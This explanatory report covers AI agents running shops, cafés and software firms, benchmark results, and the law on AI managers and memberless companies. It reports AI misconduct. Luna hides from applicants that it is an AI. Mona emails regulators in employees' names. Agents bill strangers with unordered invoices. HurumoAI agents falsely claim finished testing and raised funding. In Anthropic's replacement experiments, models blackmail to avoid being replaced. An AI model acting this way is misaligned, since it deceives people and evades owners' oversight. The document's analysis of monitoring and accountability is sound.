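Employees can correct their manager only on what they know about. daily.dev's *We gave an AI a 3 year retail lease in SF*, citing Andon Labs' launch post, reports that Luna interviewed applicants by phone and chose not to tell some of them that it was an AI, because it judged that telling them would make them less likely to take the job. Those applicants had to decide whether to work for Luna without the fact about it that they would most want to know. Luna, like the models that lied to suppliers in Vending-Bench, had a goal that was harder to reach honestly.

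Mona sent emails to city regulators in the names of two employees, according to PYMNTS. This is arguably worse because it damages the record people would later use to find out who was responsible. If an official relied on a false statement in such an email, the evidence would point to a barista who had never seen it. The owner could make this harder, without anyone having to read every message, by letting the agent send mail only from an address that identifies it as an AI.

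Mona also gave the police a sketch for a permit application and sent emails marked "EMERGENCY". Willison objects that experiments like this take up the time of people who never agreed to take part. Suppliers and police officers have to deal with Mona's mistakes whether they want to or not, while Andon Labs can choose to put up with 120 useless eggs.

### The first dismissal

In August 2026 Andon Labs reported that Luna had dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, sometimes leaving the shop closed for hours. Luna had written an attendance policy months earlier and then lost track of it. Before the dismissal, it issued warnings and arranged extra training but did nothing that affected the worker's contract.

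*That AI Store Manager In Cow Hollow Just Fired Its First Human* (Barmann, 2026) describes other problems. The employee asked to buy snacks with the company card, and Luna agreed but then changed its mind. The employee bought them anyway. Another time, the employee said they were going to a store, and Luna replied "STOP" because nobody else was there to look after the shop.

Andon Labs eventually stepped in, telling Luna to look up the rules it had written and consider whether this person still suited the job. Luna first proposed a formal warning, but then recommended that the company "part ways" with the employee. People at Andon Labs reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

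Barmann suspects that the people behind the project led Luna to this decision, and the order of events supports him. Andon Labs chose the moment, reminded Luna of the rule and asked a question that hinted at the answer. Its agents also have a record of telling people what they seem to want to hear. The dismissal is therefore poor evidence of what Luna would do unprompted.

The months before it are better evidence, because Luna handled them mostly alone. The shop lost sales because Luna failed to act, and human approval could not prevent this because Luna had proposed nothing to approve. Claudius's discounts had exposed a similar gap. An owner who worries about an agent's inaction needs some other prompt to step in, such as an alert whenever the shop opens more than half an hour late.

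Luna then moved too quickly in the other direction. It recommended a replacement who was possibly underqualified and had missed the first interview appointment.

Petersson said that a human boss would probably have dismissed the worker much sooner, so this case does not support the fear that AI managers are harsher than people. He is more worried about later models, which he says developers increasingly train to pursue goals ruthlessly. The simulated vending businesses only partly support him, since GPT-6 Astra did well there without lying. Such differences between models matter to employees because, if Andon Labs replaced the model behind Luna, they would in effect have a new manager under the same name, which might treat lateness very differently.

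### Andon Labs is the employer

Andon Labs formally employs the shop's workers, with guaranteed pay and full legal protections. Neither Luna nor Mona can employ anybody, whatever they decide in practice. In its launch post, the company added "For now" after saying that "no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgment alone".

Andon Labs is therefore legally responsible for what Luna does as a manager. In April, the news site SFist ran a headline about Luna paying female employees less. If that broke California's equal pay law, the claim would be against Andon Labs, and the fact that software had set the wages would not be a defence. The company also signed the lease, so it owes the rent for three years even if Luna spends all of the $100,000.

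The two workforces have quite different legal protection from a bad manager. A Californian employer can generally dismiss someone without giving a reason, as long as the real reason isn't an illegal one, such as the worker's race. A Swedish employer needs objective grounds and must be able to prove them if the worker sues. Mona's notes and messages might then become evidence, and the employer's case would be weaker if Mona had forgotten its own attendance policy.

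Fortune reports that the café has passed a Swedish labour inspection. Sweden's Work Environment Authority checks whether an employer looks for and deals with risks to health and safety, including heavy workloads and bullying as well as dangerous equipment. The employer must also make sure that its managers know how to prevent these risks. Passing is a good sign about the conditions Andon Labs provides, but weaker evidence about Mona's judgement, because inspectors look at how a workplace is organised at one time and do not follow a manager's decisions over months.

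### Drivers whose manager is an app

Software was managing people long before Luna, and on a far larger scale. Ride-hailing and delivery platforms use it to assign jobs, set pay and suspend accounts for millions of workers. This software makes fewer kinds of decisions than Luna does, but a suspended driver loses the income immediately. Platforms also usually treat drivers as self-employed, without the guaranteed pay that Luna's staff have.

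In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases that drivers had brought against Uber and Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company. The drivers, most of them British, could sue there because both companies handled drivers' data through Dutch subsidiaries. The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. Article 22 restricts decisions made by software alone that have legal or similarly serious effects on a person.

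In one case, Uber had closed drivers' accounts after its software flagged them for suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed the decisions, but the court found this human involvement little more than symbolic and treated the closures as automated. In the other two cases, it ordered the companies to explain how their software reached certain results, including the fraud scores Ola gave its drivers and the earnings profiles it used when allocating work. Uber and Ola had argued that explanations would expose trade secrets, but the court considered a refusal disproportionate when the decisions affected drivers so badly.

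The Uber ruling gives legal weight to Aghion and Tirole's distinction between formal and effective authority. A company can't avoid Article 22 just by having a person sign whatever the software recommends. Luna's dismissal of the worker would probably have passed this test, because people at Andon Labs had raised the matter, knew the worker's record and, with only a couple of employees, had time to consider the case. An owner who approved hundreds of dismissals a week at a few seconds each would probably fail.

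### New European rules

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives workers on digital platforms more protection than the GDPR does. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls a worker, the law presumes the worker is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Platforms must tell workers which automated systems monitor them or make decisions about them. Platforms may not process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data while the person isn't working.

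The directive is strictest about the decisions that harm workers most. Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account or contract, and workers can demand a written explanation and a review. The platform must also evaluate the effects of its systems at least every two years, with the involvement of workers' representatives. The people who oversee the software must have the authority to override it, and the directive protects them from dismissal for doing so. Without that protection, reviewers who feared for their jobs would have a good reason to agree with the system their employer paid for.

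Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Until a country does so, its platform workers generally can't rely on the directive against a private company.

The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of workplace. It classes an AI system as "high-risk" if it is intended to select job applicants, decide on promotion or dismissal, allocate tasks based on someone's behaviour or personality, or monitor and evaluate workers. The company that develops such a system must design it so that a person can understand its output, override it and stop it. The employer must assign this oversight to people with the competence and authority to do it, and must tell workers before using the system. Someone who is subject to a serious adverse decision can ask for an explanation of the part the AI played.

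These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments agreed that year delayed them until 2 December 2027. The Act has banned most systems that infer workers' emotions since February 2025. Since August 2026, it has also required developers to make sure that people who deal directly with an AI system know it is an AI, unless that is obvious.

### Which rules would reach Luna's shop

Luna's shop is in California, so European law mostly doesn't apply to it. The table compares it with the café, a rough EU equivalent.

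| Rule | Applies from | Andon Market | Andon Café |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR limits on decisions made by software alone | May 2018 | Probably not | Yes |
| Platform Work Directive | National laws due by 2 December 2026 | No | Probably not |
| AI Act: people must know they are dealing with an AI | August 2026 | No | Yes |
| AI Act: high-risk rules for hiring and managing staff | 2 December 2027 | No | Yes |
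| California's discrimination rules for automated hiring and management | October 2025 | Yes | No |

The directive probably doesn't cover the café because it defines a platform as a business that provides its service at least partly at a distance, through a website or an app, and Mona's customers order in person. A courier who collects coffee there for a delivery app would therefore have the directive's protections, but a barista managed by the AI probably would not.

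The GDPR entry for the shop is uncertain because, as with the British drivers, the location of the company's offices matters. The law can protect people outside Europe if a company handles their data through a European office. *Andon Labs*, a profile by the company's investor Y Combinator, lists jobs in San Francisco and Stockholm. If the Stockholm office runs Luna's systems, the Californian clerks might have a claim.

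California had no equivalent to the European rules on human decisions when Luna's employee lost their job. In October 2025 the governor vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. Andon Labs therefore reviewed the dismissal voluntarily, and a less careful owner could have let the agent's recommendation take effect automatically.

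### Pion

In September 2026 Andon Labs began to offer outsiders Pion, the system that runs its own businesses. Pion is "designed to run any company fully autonomously". Customers can hand an existing business or a new idea to agents that have email, a phone, a bank account, a web browser and secure computers. Pion is a research preview with a waiting list, and Andon Labs wants it to produce far more experiments, in more industries, than the company could run itself.

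Early customers for AI managers may not make a profit. The shop and the café lost money, and all fifteen AI-founded businesses shown on Andon Labs' Make Me a Million-Bench page in December 2026 were losing money too. Together, the fifteen had made twelve sales and lost $2,742. An owner might happily risk such a small sum, but a business with a lease and employees can lose a lot more before anyone notices.

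Pion also separates the roles of agent supplier and employer, both of which Andon Labs holds in its own shop. If a customer's agent hires people, the customer would normally be their employer, and the workers would depend on that customer for guaranteed pay and a proper review of dismissals. The customer may also know much less than Andon Labs about how these agents fail. Andon Labs noticed that Luna had forgotten its attendance policy partly because studying Luna is its business, whereas someone who bought Pion to avoid managing a shop would have less reason to check.

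Andon Labs acknowledges that large numbers of unattended businesses could cause more accidents, and argues that strong automated monitoring has to come first. On its Y Combinator profile, the company calls safety from humans in the loop "a mirage". This is partly right, because a tired person who approves everything adds little protection. But an automated monitor can be as lenient as the agent it watches, as Anthropic's AI chief executive was. A monitor would help most if it checked facts the agent can't alter, such as bank records and the hours staff actually worked.

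From December 2027, if European customers used Pion to hire or dismiss staff, Andon Labs would have to build in a way for a person to understand and override Pion's decisions, and the customer would have to appoint someone able to do so. Customers could still let the agent manage stock and prices, but it would be illegal to give it full autonomy over staff.

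## AI agents in charge of a whole software company

A software company should suit an AI manager better than a shop or a café, because its product, payments and records are all on computers. But the effects of a bad decision may not show up in its accounts for months. Researchers have tested AI agents on simulated software companies, and in 2026 a few firms began letting agents run real ones.

### How CEO-Bench works

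Researchers at Princeton University built CEO-Bench, a test in which an agent runs a fictional subscription software company, NovaMind, for 500 simulated days. The agent starts with $1 million and no customers. Its score is the cash it has at the end, and the run stops if the balance falls below zero. According to The Decoder's *Only three AI models finished above starting capital*, the agent has 34 tools and a database of 19 tables. It sets prices, buys advertising, pays for research and server capacity, runs customer support and negotiates with large clients. It does most of this by writing programs, which can apply a decision to thousands of customers at once.

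Each customer has a budget and a minimum standard of quality, both hidden from the agent, and expects more from a product that costs more. On each monthly billing day, the customer in effect checks whether

Q ≥ R(p)

where Q is the quality the customer experiences and R(p) is the quality that customer requires at price p. If no plan on offer passes, the customer cancels.

Raising Q costs money, and each further improvement costs more than the last. When the agent improves the product for one group of customers, the gain is proportional to log(1 + x/5,000), where x is the daily spending in dollars. Tripling spending from $5,000 to $15,000 a day therefore only doubles the gain. Overloaded servers, outages, unanswered support requests and advertisements inside the product lower Q. New customers add to the server load, so growth can drive customers away.

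Competitors raise R by occasionally launching something better, after which all customers expect more. The rival can also copy between 20% and 50% of the general improvements the agent has built up, so a gain of 10 points might shrink to 5 after one launch. Improvements for a single group of customers are harder to copy. Claude Fable 5 spent 88% of its development money on them in its best run, whereas the much weaker Grok 4.20 spent 11%.

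The hardest part is that costs arrive immediately and results arrive late. Research projects take days or weeks, and revenue comes in only on billing days. Even customers' moods lag behind events, because the simulator updates satisfaction, S, as a running average:

S today = λ · S yesterday + (1 − λ) · (Q − R)

Suppose λ is 0.9 and customers have long had a quality surplus of 10 points. The service then deteriorates overnight, leaving them 10 points short. S stays above zero for six more days. Support requests, public complaints and the company's reputation all depend on S, so the agent gets little warning in the first week. A damaged reputation makes advertising less effective for some time after the agent repairs the service.

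An agent or owner who judges the agent's decisions by the next week's bank balance will often draw the wrong conclusion. In Fable 5's best run, the balance fell from $1 million to about $626,000 in the first 30 days but eventually reached $12.6 million. An owner who had arranged to take over after a loss of a third would have stopped the most successful run of the test.

### A fixed-rule program beat every model

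The table shows some of the results from the July 2026 version of CEO-Bench, which covered 16 models.

| Manager | Best final balance | Bankruptcies in three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-rule program | $15.8 million | – |
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | $365,000 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | $75,000 | 0 |
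| Grok 4.20 | $0 | 3 |

Only the top three models ever finished with more money than they started with, and four models went bankrupt in every run. The researchers estimate, very roughly, that a company could earn at most $2.2 billion in this market.

The fixed-rule program doesn't use a language model. It sets its prices once, concentrates on one group of customers and adjusts server capacity to recent use. The comparison is a little unfair to the AI models because the researchers tried 24 versions of the program on the same simulated market and reported the best. The program also knew which advertising channel worked best for its customers, which the agents had to spend money to find out. Still, the agents could have used a simple, steady strategy, and none of them made as much money as the program with a more complicated one.

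In June, The Decoder reported much higher scores from an earlier version of the test: $47.15 million for Fable 5, $27.8 million for Opus 4.8 and $21.3 million for GPT-5.5. In July, GPT-5.5's best run ended with about $33,000. The fixed-rule program scored the same both times, so the revision probably changed how the agents worked more than it changed the market. Another problem with the June results is that Fable 5 refused to continue one run, and Opus 4.8 handled some of the requests in Fable 5's other two runs.

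Three runs per model are too few to rank the leaders. A model that goes bankrupt half the time is as likely to fail once in three runs as twice, so luck alone could explain the difference between Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All the runs also used the same random seed, the number that fixes the simulator's chance events, so a strategy that suits this market might fail in another. The table reports each model's best run, which makes erratic models look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol's other two runs ended in bankruptcy around day 190, so its average was under $4 million. An owner handing over their only company should care more about the bankruptcies than about the best run.

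The July results don't include Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, which would probably do better. On Vending-Bench 2, the simulated vending business, Fable 5 averaged about $5,700, and GPT-6 Astra later averaged nearly three times as much.

GPT-5.6 Sol had no customers by day 420, and Opus 4.8 lost all of its customers around the middle of its best run. Both still scored well because only cash counted. A real owner left with plenty of cash but no customers would have lost most of what made the company worth owning. The same thing could happen to someone who sets a real AI manager a target for year-end cash.

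CEO-Bench also leaves out legal compliance, security and raising money from investors, and it reduces the product to a single quality score. A good result would therefore be weak evidence that an agent can decide what to build or keep the company within the law.

### Notes that an owner could read

*YC-Bench* (He, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tests another part of the job, learning whom to trust. An agent gets $200,000 and a fixed staff, and spends a simulated year choosing contracts and assigning employees to them. About a third of the work on offer comes from dishonest clients. Once the agent accepts one of their jobs, the amount of work grows until the deadline is nearly impossible to meet, and missing it costs 35% of the advertised fee. The agent can see only its last 20 turns, so it has to write anything it will need later in a notepad.

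Seven of the 12 models finished below their starting capital on average. Only Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and the Chinese model GLM-5 averaged more than $1 million. Dishonest clients caused 47% of the bankruptcies. In two-thirds of the runs, the agent never wrote down a list of clients to avoid. Half of the models took dishonest clients' jobs more often than if they had chosen at random. The test used three random seeds, so its results depend less on a single market than CEO-Bench's do.

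He et al. found that notepad use predicted success better than anything else. This helps an owner, who could open the notepad and see within a minute that the agent has no list of bad clients. Finding the same fault by reading individual contracts would take far longer. The agent is also likely to be franker in its notes than in a report to the owner, because it writes the notes for its own use.

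### Starting a real company in three days

Agents with real money have done worse than agents in simulations. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes a trial in which seven models each got $300, an unlocked computer, a bank account, an account with the payment company Stripe, and the instruction "Make as much money as you can, starting now." In 72 hours they sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing except $5 that one agent paid itself. Running the models cost about $2,800.

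Qwen 3.8, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, set up a service that checks software code and emailed people whose code was public. When it reached the limits on its email accounts, it switched to sending Stripe invoices, because Stripe emails them to recipients. It billed strangers $12,350 for work they had not ordered. In its written reasoning, it considered whether an uninvited invoice was too aggressive and concluded that this was "a legitimate sales action". Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses from the forum Hacker News to advertise a CV-rewriting service. One recipient complained publicly of getting about three emails a day. Grok also switched to invoices when it could send no more emails, but it billed only $81.

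Bottleneck Labs stopped both agents and voided the invoices, but it found out about the spam from the people who received it. The email limits worked for a while, then failed because the agents had another way to reach strangers. An owner who wants to prevent spam needs a rule against contacting strangers at all, and a person or program that watches every channel the agent could use.

*AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) describes the Make Me a Million-Bench trial, in which three models each started five businesses with $1,000 apiece. Andon Labs banned cold outreach and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours. All fifteen businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra had the smallest average loss, $89, because it spent very little, but it sold nothing. Claude Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales but lost about $203 per business, and Gemini 4 Neon lost about $256.

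Hardly any founder makes a profit in the first three days, so the two trials give little evidence about whether these models could build a company over a year. They give better evidence about how instructions affect the agents' behaviour. Two agents harassed strangers when they were given no limits on how to find customers. When agents were given strict limits and ranked by profit, the one that did the least came first.

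### Steve-001 and its three businesses

Skyfall AI, a San Francisco start-up, avoided having to find its first customers by buying businesses that already had some. In November 2026 it launched Steve-001, a network of AI agents that runs three small online businesses it had bought. Two of the founders had earlier started Maluuba, an AI laboratory that Microsoft bought in 2017.

Skyfall had reason to doubt that a language model alone could do this. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Skyfall AI launches Steve-001 to run 3 businesses it acquired* that the company built a simulated amusement park in 2025 and found that people ran it several times better than the leading models did. Steve therefore also uses what Skyfall calls a world model, a program that represents how customers, product use, revenue and costs affect each other. Before buying an advertising campaign, for example, Steve can estimate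 the sales and cost of two alternatives. Afterwards it compares the forecast with the results and corrects the program. The best agents in CEO-Bench wrote similar forecasting programs for themselves.

All the results come from Skyfall AI, and they are mixed. Monthly revenue at one business grew by 127.7%. Revenue at another had been falling for five years. Skyfall describes it as stabilised, while Stanciuc adds that it was still 3% below its level at the time of purchase. The third business had been on Steve for only a week.

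The growth at the first business is hard to interpret. Skyfall measured it over a quarter but had been running the business on Steve for "over two months", so some of the growth may have come before Steve took over. The figures also cover revenue but not profit, and a small firm can double its revenue by winning a handful of customers, or by spending more on advertising than the new customers bring in. Any competent new owner might have improved a neglected business, so a fair test would compare it with similar businesses run by human managers.

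### Rules that Steve can change

During a routine website update, Steve's growth agent assigned the engineering agent to put the new version online. The engineering agent immediately sent the task back, and the two kept passing it to each other. Neither took responsibility, and one of them lacked the access needed to make the change. A human employee would probably have grown annoyed and asked somebody. Steve eventually changed its own rules so that a coordinating agent now decides who does what when two agents disagree.

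This looks like good management. It also means that Steve can reorganise the owner's firm by rewriting its code, its agents' instructions, its world model and the tests it uses to check its own work. The power to rewrite tests deserves the most attention, because a manager who sets its own tests can improve its results by making the tests easier. Skyfall says it records each change, the problem that led to it and its effect on later work, which gives an owner a record to inspect.

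A separate program, the policy engine, limits Steve by checking each action before it happens. It compares the type of decision, the money involved and the effect on customers with a list of rules. It can then allow the action, allow it and notify the owner, hold it for approval, or block it. In Skyfall AI's example, Steve can refund up to $30 without asking, and larger refunds need the owner's approval. The owner also sets the business's goals and decides what Steve may do.

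Requiring human approval for large decisions and notifying the owner of others is better than the arrangement in Anthropic's office shop, where people controlled purchases but not discounts and credits. Notification works like Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation, in which the principal can still step in afterwards. But a limit on single refunds doesn't limit their total. An agent could issue a hundred $29 refunds, each under the limit, and spend $2,900 without requesting approval, so the owner would also need a daily limit.

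The policy engine applies some rules that the system has learnt over time as well as those the owner wrote. Skyfall says Steve's changes to itself must stay within the owner's limits. That holds only if the owner's rules always take priority and Steve cannot edit them, so an owner should test both conditions before giving the system access to a bank account.

For now Skyfall is both Steve's developer and the owner of the businesses, so it would normally be responsible for any harm they do to customers. It plans to spend $2 million on five more start-ups, which it wants Steve to run completely autonomously. Stanciuc cites an earlier report that workers at the companies it buys would get a "generous departure package". The companies would then lose the people best placed to notice that something was wrong.

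### Work that HurumoAI's agents only claimed to have done

Steve's method of comparing forecasts with results works only if the results are real. The American journalist Evan Ratliff learned how easily reported results can be false when he founded HurumoAI, a start-up whose executives and staff were nearly all AI agents. He described it in *Wired* in November 2025 and in his podcast *Shell Game*. The company was developing Sloth Surf, an app that wastes time on the internet for users who are tempted to do so themselves, then sends them a summary.

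Ash Roy, the agent in charge of technology, phoned Ratliff and falsely reported that user testing was complete and that the app now ran much faster on phones. Kyle Law, the AI chief executive, falsely claimed to have raised a seven-figure sum from investors. Ratliff had given each agent a written memory of what it had done. These false claims went into the memories, and the agents treated them as facts from then on.

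This weakens the case for relying on an agent's private notes. An agent has no motive to deceive itself, but it can still record something false and build on it. Its notes are good evidence of what it believes and plans, but to find out whether user testing took place, the owner has to look for the users who took part.

HurumoAI's agents also needed a person to start and stop them. They did nothing until a message or a scheduled task prompted them, and could then carry on far too long. When Ratliff joked about a company outing, they planned it among themselves until they had used up the $30 of credit he had bought to run them. He later got useful meetings out of them by limiting how often each could speak. The company produced a working version of Sloth Surf after a few months, but Ratliff was doing much of the management, including working out which of the agents' claimed achievements were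 real.

### Whether an owner can dismiss an AI manager

An owner who catches an AI manager inventing results would normally want the power to replace it. In June 2025 Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a set of experiments on what 16 AI models from several developers do when they learn that a company is about to replace them.

In the best-known experiment, Anthropic gave a model a harmless goal, such as promoting American industrial competitiveness, and control of a fictional company's email. The model learnt from the emails that an executive was having an affair and planned to replace it that afternoon with a model that had a different goal. It could write to anyone, and nobody had told it to protect itself. Anthropic tested each model 100 times. In 96% of runs, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash threatened to reveal the affair unless the executive cancelled the plan. GPT-4.1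 and Grok 3 Beta did so in 80% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

Anthropic then varied the set-up to find the cause. For some models, the threat of replacement alone led to misconduct, even when the successor would have the same goal. In a related experiment, a conflict between the model's goal and the company's new direction led models to leak confidential documents even when nobody planned to replace them. With neither a threat nor a conflict, the models almost never misbehaved. Direct instructions against such behaviour reduced it but didn't end it.

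These rates don't predict how often a real AI manager would blackmail its owner. Anthropic invented the company, wrote the emails so that the affair and the shutdown stood out, and left the model few other ways to protect its goal. Anthropic had not seen this behaviour in real use. The models may have treated the scenario as a story in which blackmail was the expected next step. But when Anthropic asked Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was real, the model blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of those in which it concluded that it was a test.

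Later models behave much better in this experiment. Anthropic reports in *Teaching Claude Why* (2026) that none of its models since Claude Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has used blackmail in it. Training on similar dilemmas helped only a little, while teaching the model the reasons for good behaviour carried over better to new situations. The improvement is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the experiment is famous and newer models are better at recognising tests. When Anthropic suppressed internal signals of test awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5, some kinds of misconduct became more common.

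An owner can make dismissal safer without knowing how a particular model would react. Anthropic's fictional company discussed the model's replacement in a mailbox that the model controlled, which no sensible board would do with a human chief executive. The owner should keep the controls for the agent's bank account, email and servers where the agent can't reach them, and cut off its access before announcing the dismissal. Bottleneck Labs halted its two misbehaving agents and disabled their accounts.

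The owner's dependence on the agent may be a harder problem than the agent's resistance. After a year, an AI manager of a software company could have written most of the product, the forecasts and the rules for dividing work among its agents. The owner could still switch it off within a minute, but might then have a company that nobody understands, as with Hart's indispensable mine manager. If Skyfall ever rents Steve to other owners, Steve's log of changes would help a successor, provided the contract lets those owners keep the log and the world model after they leave.

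## Companies without human owners or directors

Every business described so far had an owner who could dismiss its AI manager. American law may already allow a business with no owner. Bayern (2014), in *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC*, explained how to create a memberless company, a limited liability company (LLC) that has no human or corporate owner and acts as a program directs. LLCs are very common in the United States. Their owners, called members, are not normally liable for the company's debts and can arrange its management almost however they like in a private contract called the operating agreement.

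In this arrangement, the company is the legal person, so it owns the property, signs the contracts and appears in court. The program has no legal rights, but it decides what the company does. Bayern's example was a network of vending machines whose software pays people in bitcoin to install and restock them. Luna, the AI manager of the San Francisco shop, needed Andon Labs to sign the lease, but a program in charge of a memberless company could have that company sign the lease.

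### Four steps to a company without members

*Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (Bayern, 2019) sets out the procedure in four steps. The table matches the steps to sections of the Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act (RULLCA), a model law on which more than twenty US states base their own. Section numbers are from the 2006 version.

| Step | Legal basis | In dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| The founder files the papers for an LLC and becomes its only member | Section 201, on forming a company | No |
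| The founder adopts an operating agreement that binds the company to follow the program's output | Section 110, which lets the agreement govern the company's activities | Slightly, because a court might find the agreement too vague |
| The founder transfers the program and any equipment to the company | Section 402, on contributing property | No |
| The founder withdraws | Section 601, on withdrawal, and section 701, on dissolution | Yes |

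Under section 701 of RULLCA, an LLC dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. But this rule is not on RULLCA's list of rules that an operating agreement cannot change, so Bayern concludes that the founder can extend the period indefinitely or delete the rule. New York's statute allows 180 days without members "or such other period" as the operating agreement provides.

If a court required every LLC to have a member, the founder could create two LLCs, make each a member of the other, and then withdraw from both. Each company would still have a member, but no person would own either.

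A founder could even keep human members but make them powerless. Bayern imagines paying 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join a company whose agreement requires 990 of them to approve any change. Eleven members could block a change by refusing, and he suggests paying 20 in advance to vote no.

### Scherer's objection and Bayern's answer

*Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (Scherer 2018) argues that LLC statutes do not allow a company to remain permanently without members. New York defines an LLC as "an unincorporated organization of one or more persons", so in Scherer's view a company that loses its last member stops being an LLC. The statutes also describe management by members or by managers, and he takes this to mean that an LLC must have one or the other. He expects courts to reject a permanently memberless company as absurd.

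Bayern replies that a definition does not override the working rules of a statute. New York's rules allow for a period in which an LLC has no members, so its definition can't make such a period impossible. RULLCA defines a member-managed company as one that is not manager-managed, so every LLC is one or the other, even if it has no members. Virginia allows people to form an LLC before it has any members, and people use such rules to keep "shelf" companies ready until they need them.

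Bayern also doubts that the question would reach a judge in time. Suppose a robot's company buys a house for $350,000, and the neighbours find out eight months later, when the house is worth $390,000. The neighbours have lost nothing, so it is unclear what they could sue for, and the seller has no good claim to get the house back. Even if a court dissolved the company, it would still exist while somebody settled its affairs, which can take years.

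Bayern has the better argument about definitions, but his examples of memberless companies are all temporary. A shelf company has no members only until its first one joins, and New York gives the last member's representative 180 days to bring in a new one. A judge could accept both examples and still refuse to read "such other period" as "for ever". Two companies that own each other are harder to challenge, because each always has a member. LoPucki (2018), in *Algorithmic Entities*, calls Bayern's reading of the statutes questionable but accepts that this arrangement would work.

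### Why LoPucki thinks they are dangerous

Without a company, a program can encrypt someone's files and collect a ransom in bitcoin, but it can't open a bank account, rent an office or sue a debtor. It could pretend to be a person, but someone may discover the fraud. A company gives it an ordinary legal identity, which LoPucki notes can cost as little as seventy dollars.

Bayern sees little extra danger, because a program can already do all this with the help of one willing person. LoPucki replies that the person makes a big difference, because almost any human would refuse to go beyond some point and can be imprisoned or shamed. A program has no such limits unless somebody builds them in. A memberless company removes the last person who could act as a check, as a bookkeeper does by refusing to falsify the accounts.

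Such a program could also protect itself against bans by setting up copies in several jurisdictions. In LoPucki's example, ten jurisdictions are each considering a ban that has a 90% chance of passing. If the program had a company in each, one company would survive on average. If the ten jurisdictions decide independently, the chance that at least one company survives is about 65%.

LoPucki expects memberless companies to prosper most in crime because nobody can imprison them. He also argues that nobody can deter the program running such a company from its goals, but he distinguishes those goals from the means of achieving them. The law therefore still has some power over the means. If a court can find a company's money and seizes it whenever the company cheats its customers, it can make cheating a poor way to pursue any goal.

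LoPucki suggests that founders might give up a profitable company to support a cause after their death, finance terrorism, satisfy their curiosity or avoid liability. He and Bayern disagree about liability. LoPucki points out that if the program running the company later commits a crime, prosecutors may be unable to prove that the founder intended it. Bayern argues that an LLC protects its members from the company's debts but not from the consequences of their own negligence, so anyone who releases a dangerous program could still have to pay for the damage. Both could be right, since negligence is easier to prove than intent. But the victim would first have to find the founder, whom an LLC's public filings often don't name.

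### States that sell company charters

Bayern says legislatures could easily amend their LLC laws to ban memberless companies. LoPucki considers that nearly impossible, because governments compete to register companies. A company can register in one place and do business almost anywhere else, and the law of the place where it registered still governs its internal affairs. Registration also brings in money, with filing fees and franchise taxes supplying 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004. A state that banned memberless companies would therefore lose registrations to places that allowed them.

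Some states are moving the other way. Bayern (2019), in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law*, cites a Vermont law under which an LLC can use blockchain technology for all of its governance. (A blockchain is a shared digital ledger that no single party controls.)

LoPucki thinks preventing such companies would take four changes: regulating how developers program general AI, banning programs from controlling companies, making every company disclose its real owners, and tracing international payments automatically. He doubted that Congress would require disclosure, citing an estimate that a 2016 bill had a 1% chance of passing. Congress did pass the Corporate Transparency Act in January 2021, which required most small companies to report their owners to the Treasury. But in March 2025 the Treasury exempted all companies formed in the United States.

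### What directors must do themselves

An AI has less legal scope to run a corporation, the form most large American firms take, than to run an LLC. Delaware, where many of those firms register, requires corporate directors to be natural persons, meaning humans. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* defends this distinction, arguing that AI managers should be limited to private firms that are not corporations because corporations' failures can do more harm to society.

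However, Delaware's requirement for human directors may apply only to corporations that choose to have directors. The statute gives management to a board unless the corporation's certificate provides otherwise. To test this, LoPucki formed BA 230 Corporation, whose certificate stated that it had no board and that an LLC would manage it. Delaware issued the charter, which supports this reading, though a registry's acceptance is much weaker evidence than a court ruling.

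An ordinary board can still delegate much of its work. Delaware law requires a company to be managed "by or under the direction of" its board, so directors can leave daily management to officers, and presumably to software under those officers. But directors must make some decisions themselves, such as approving a merger. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors grossly negligent for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting, relying on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. A board that accepted an AI's merger recommendation as quickly would risk the same finding.

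Directors have some protection if they rely in good faith on the company's records, its officers or carefully chosen experts. An AI system is not a person, so it probably doesn't count as an officer or an expert. A cautious board would ask somebody qualified to check the system's analysis and vouch for it.

Directors also have a duty of oversight, which Delaware's courts developed from the *Caremark* case of 1996. They breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system that reports serious problems to them, or if they knowingly ignore the one they have. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court let a shareholder sue the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. According to the complaint, the board had no food-safety committee and no regular process for discussing food safety.

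The duty requires only an honest attempt. The retailer in the first section, who reads 50 of her AI's 10,000 daily decisions, would probably satisfy it if she were a director, even though she takes about forty days to catch a harmful one. A director who had never asked for any report on the AI would be more likely to have breached it.

Directors' duty of oversight is weakest when the AI both makes the decisions and writes the reports. If it leaves out a problem, directors who honestly didn't know about it are probably not liable. A human officer who concealed the same problem could be personally liable, because a Delaware court held in 2023, in a case about McDonald's, that officers also have a duty of oversight. Replacing that officer with an AI system therefore leaves shareholders with one fewer person to sue.

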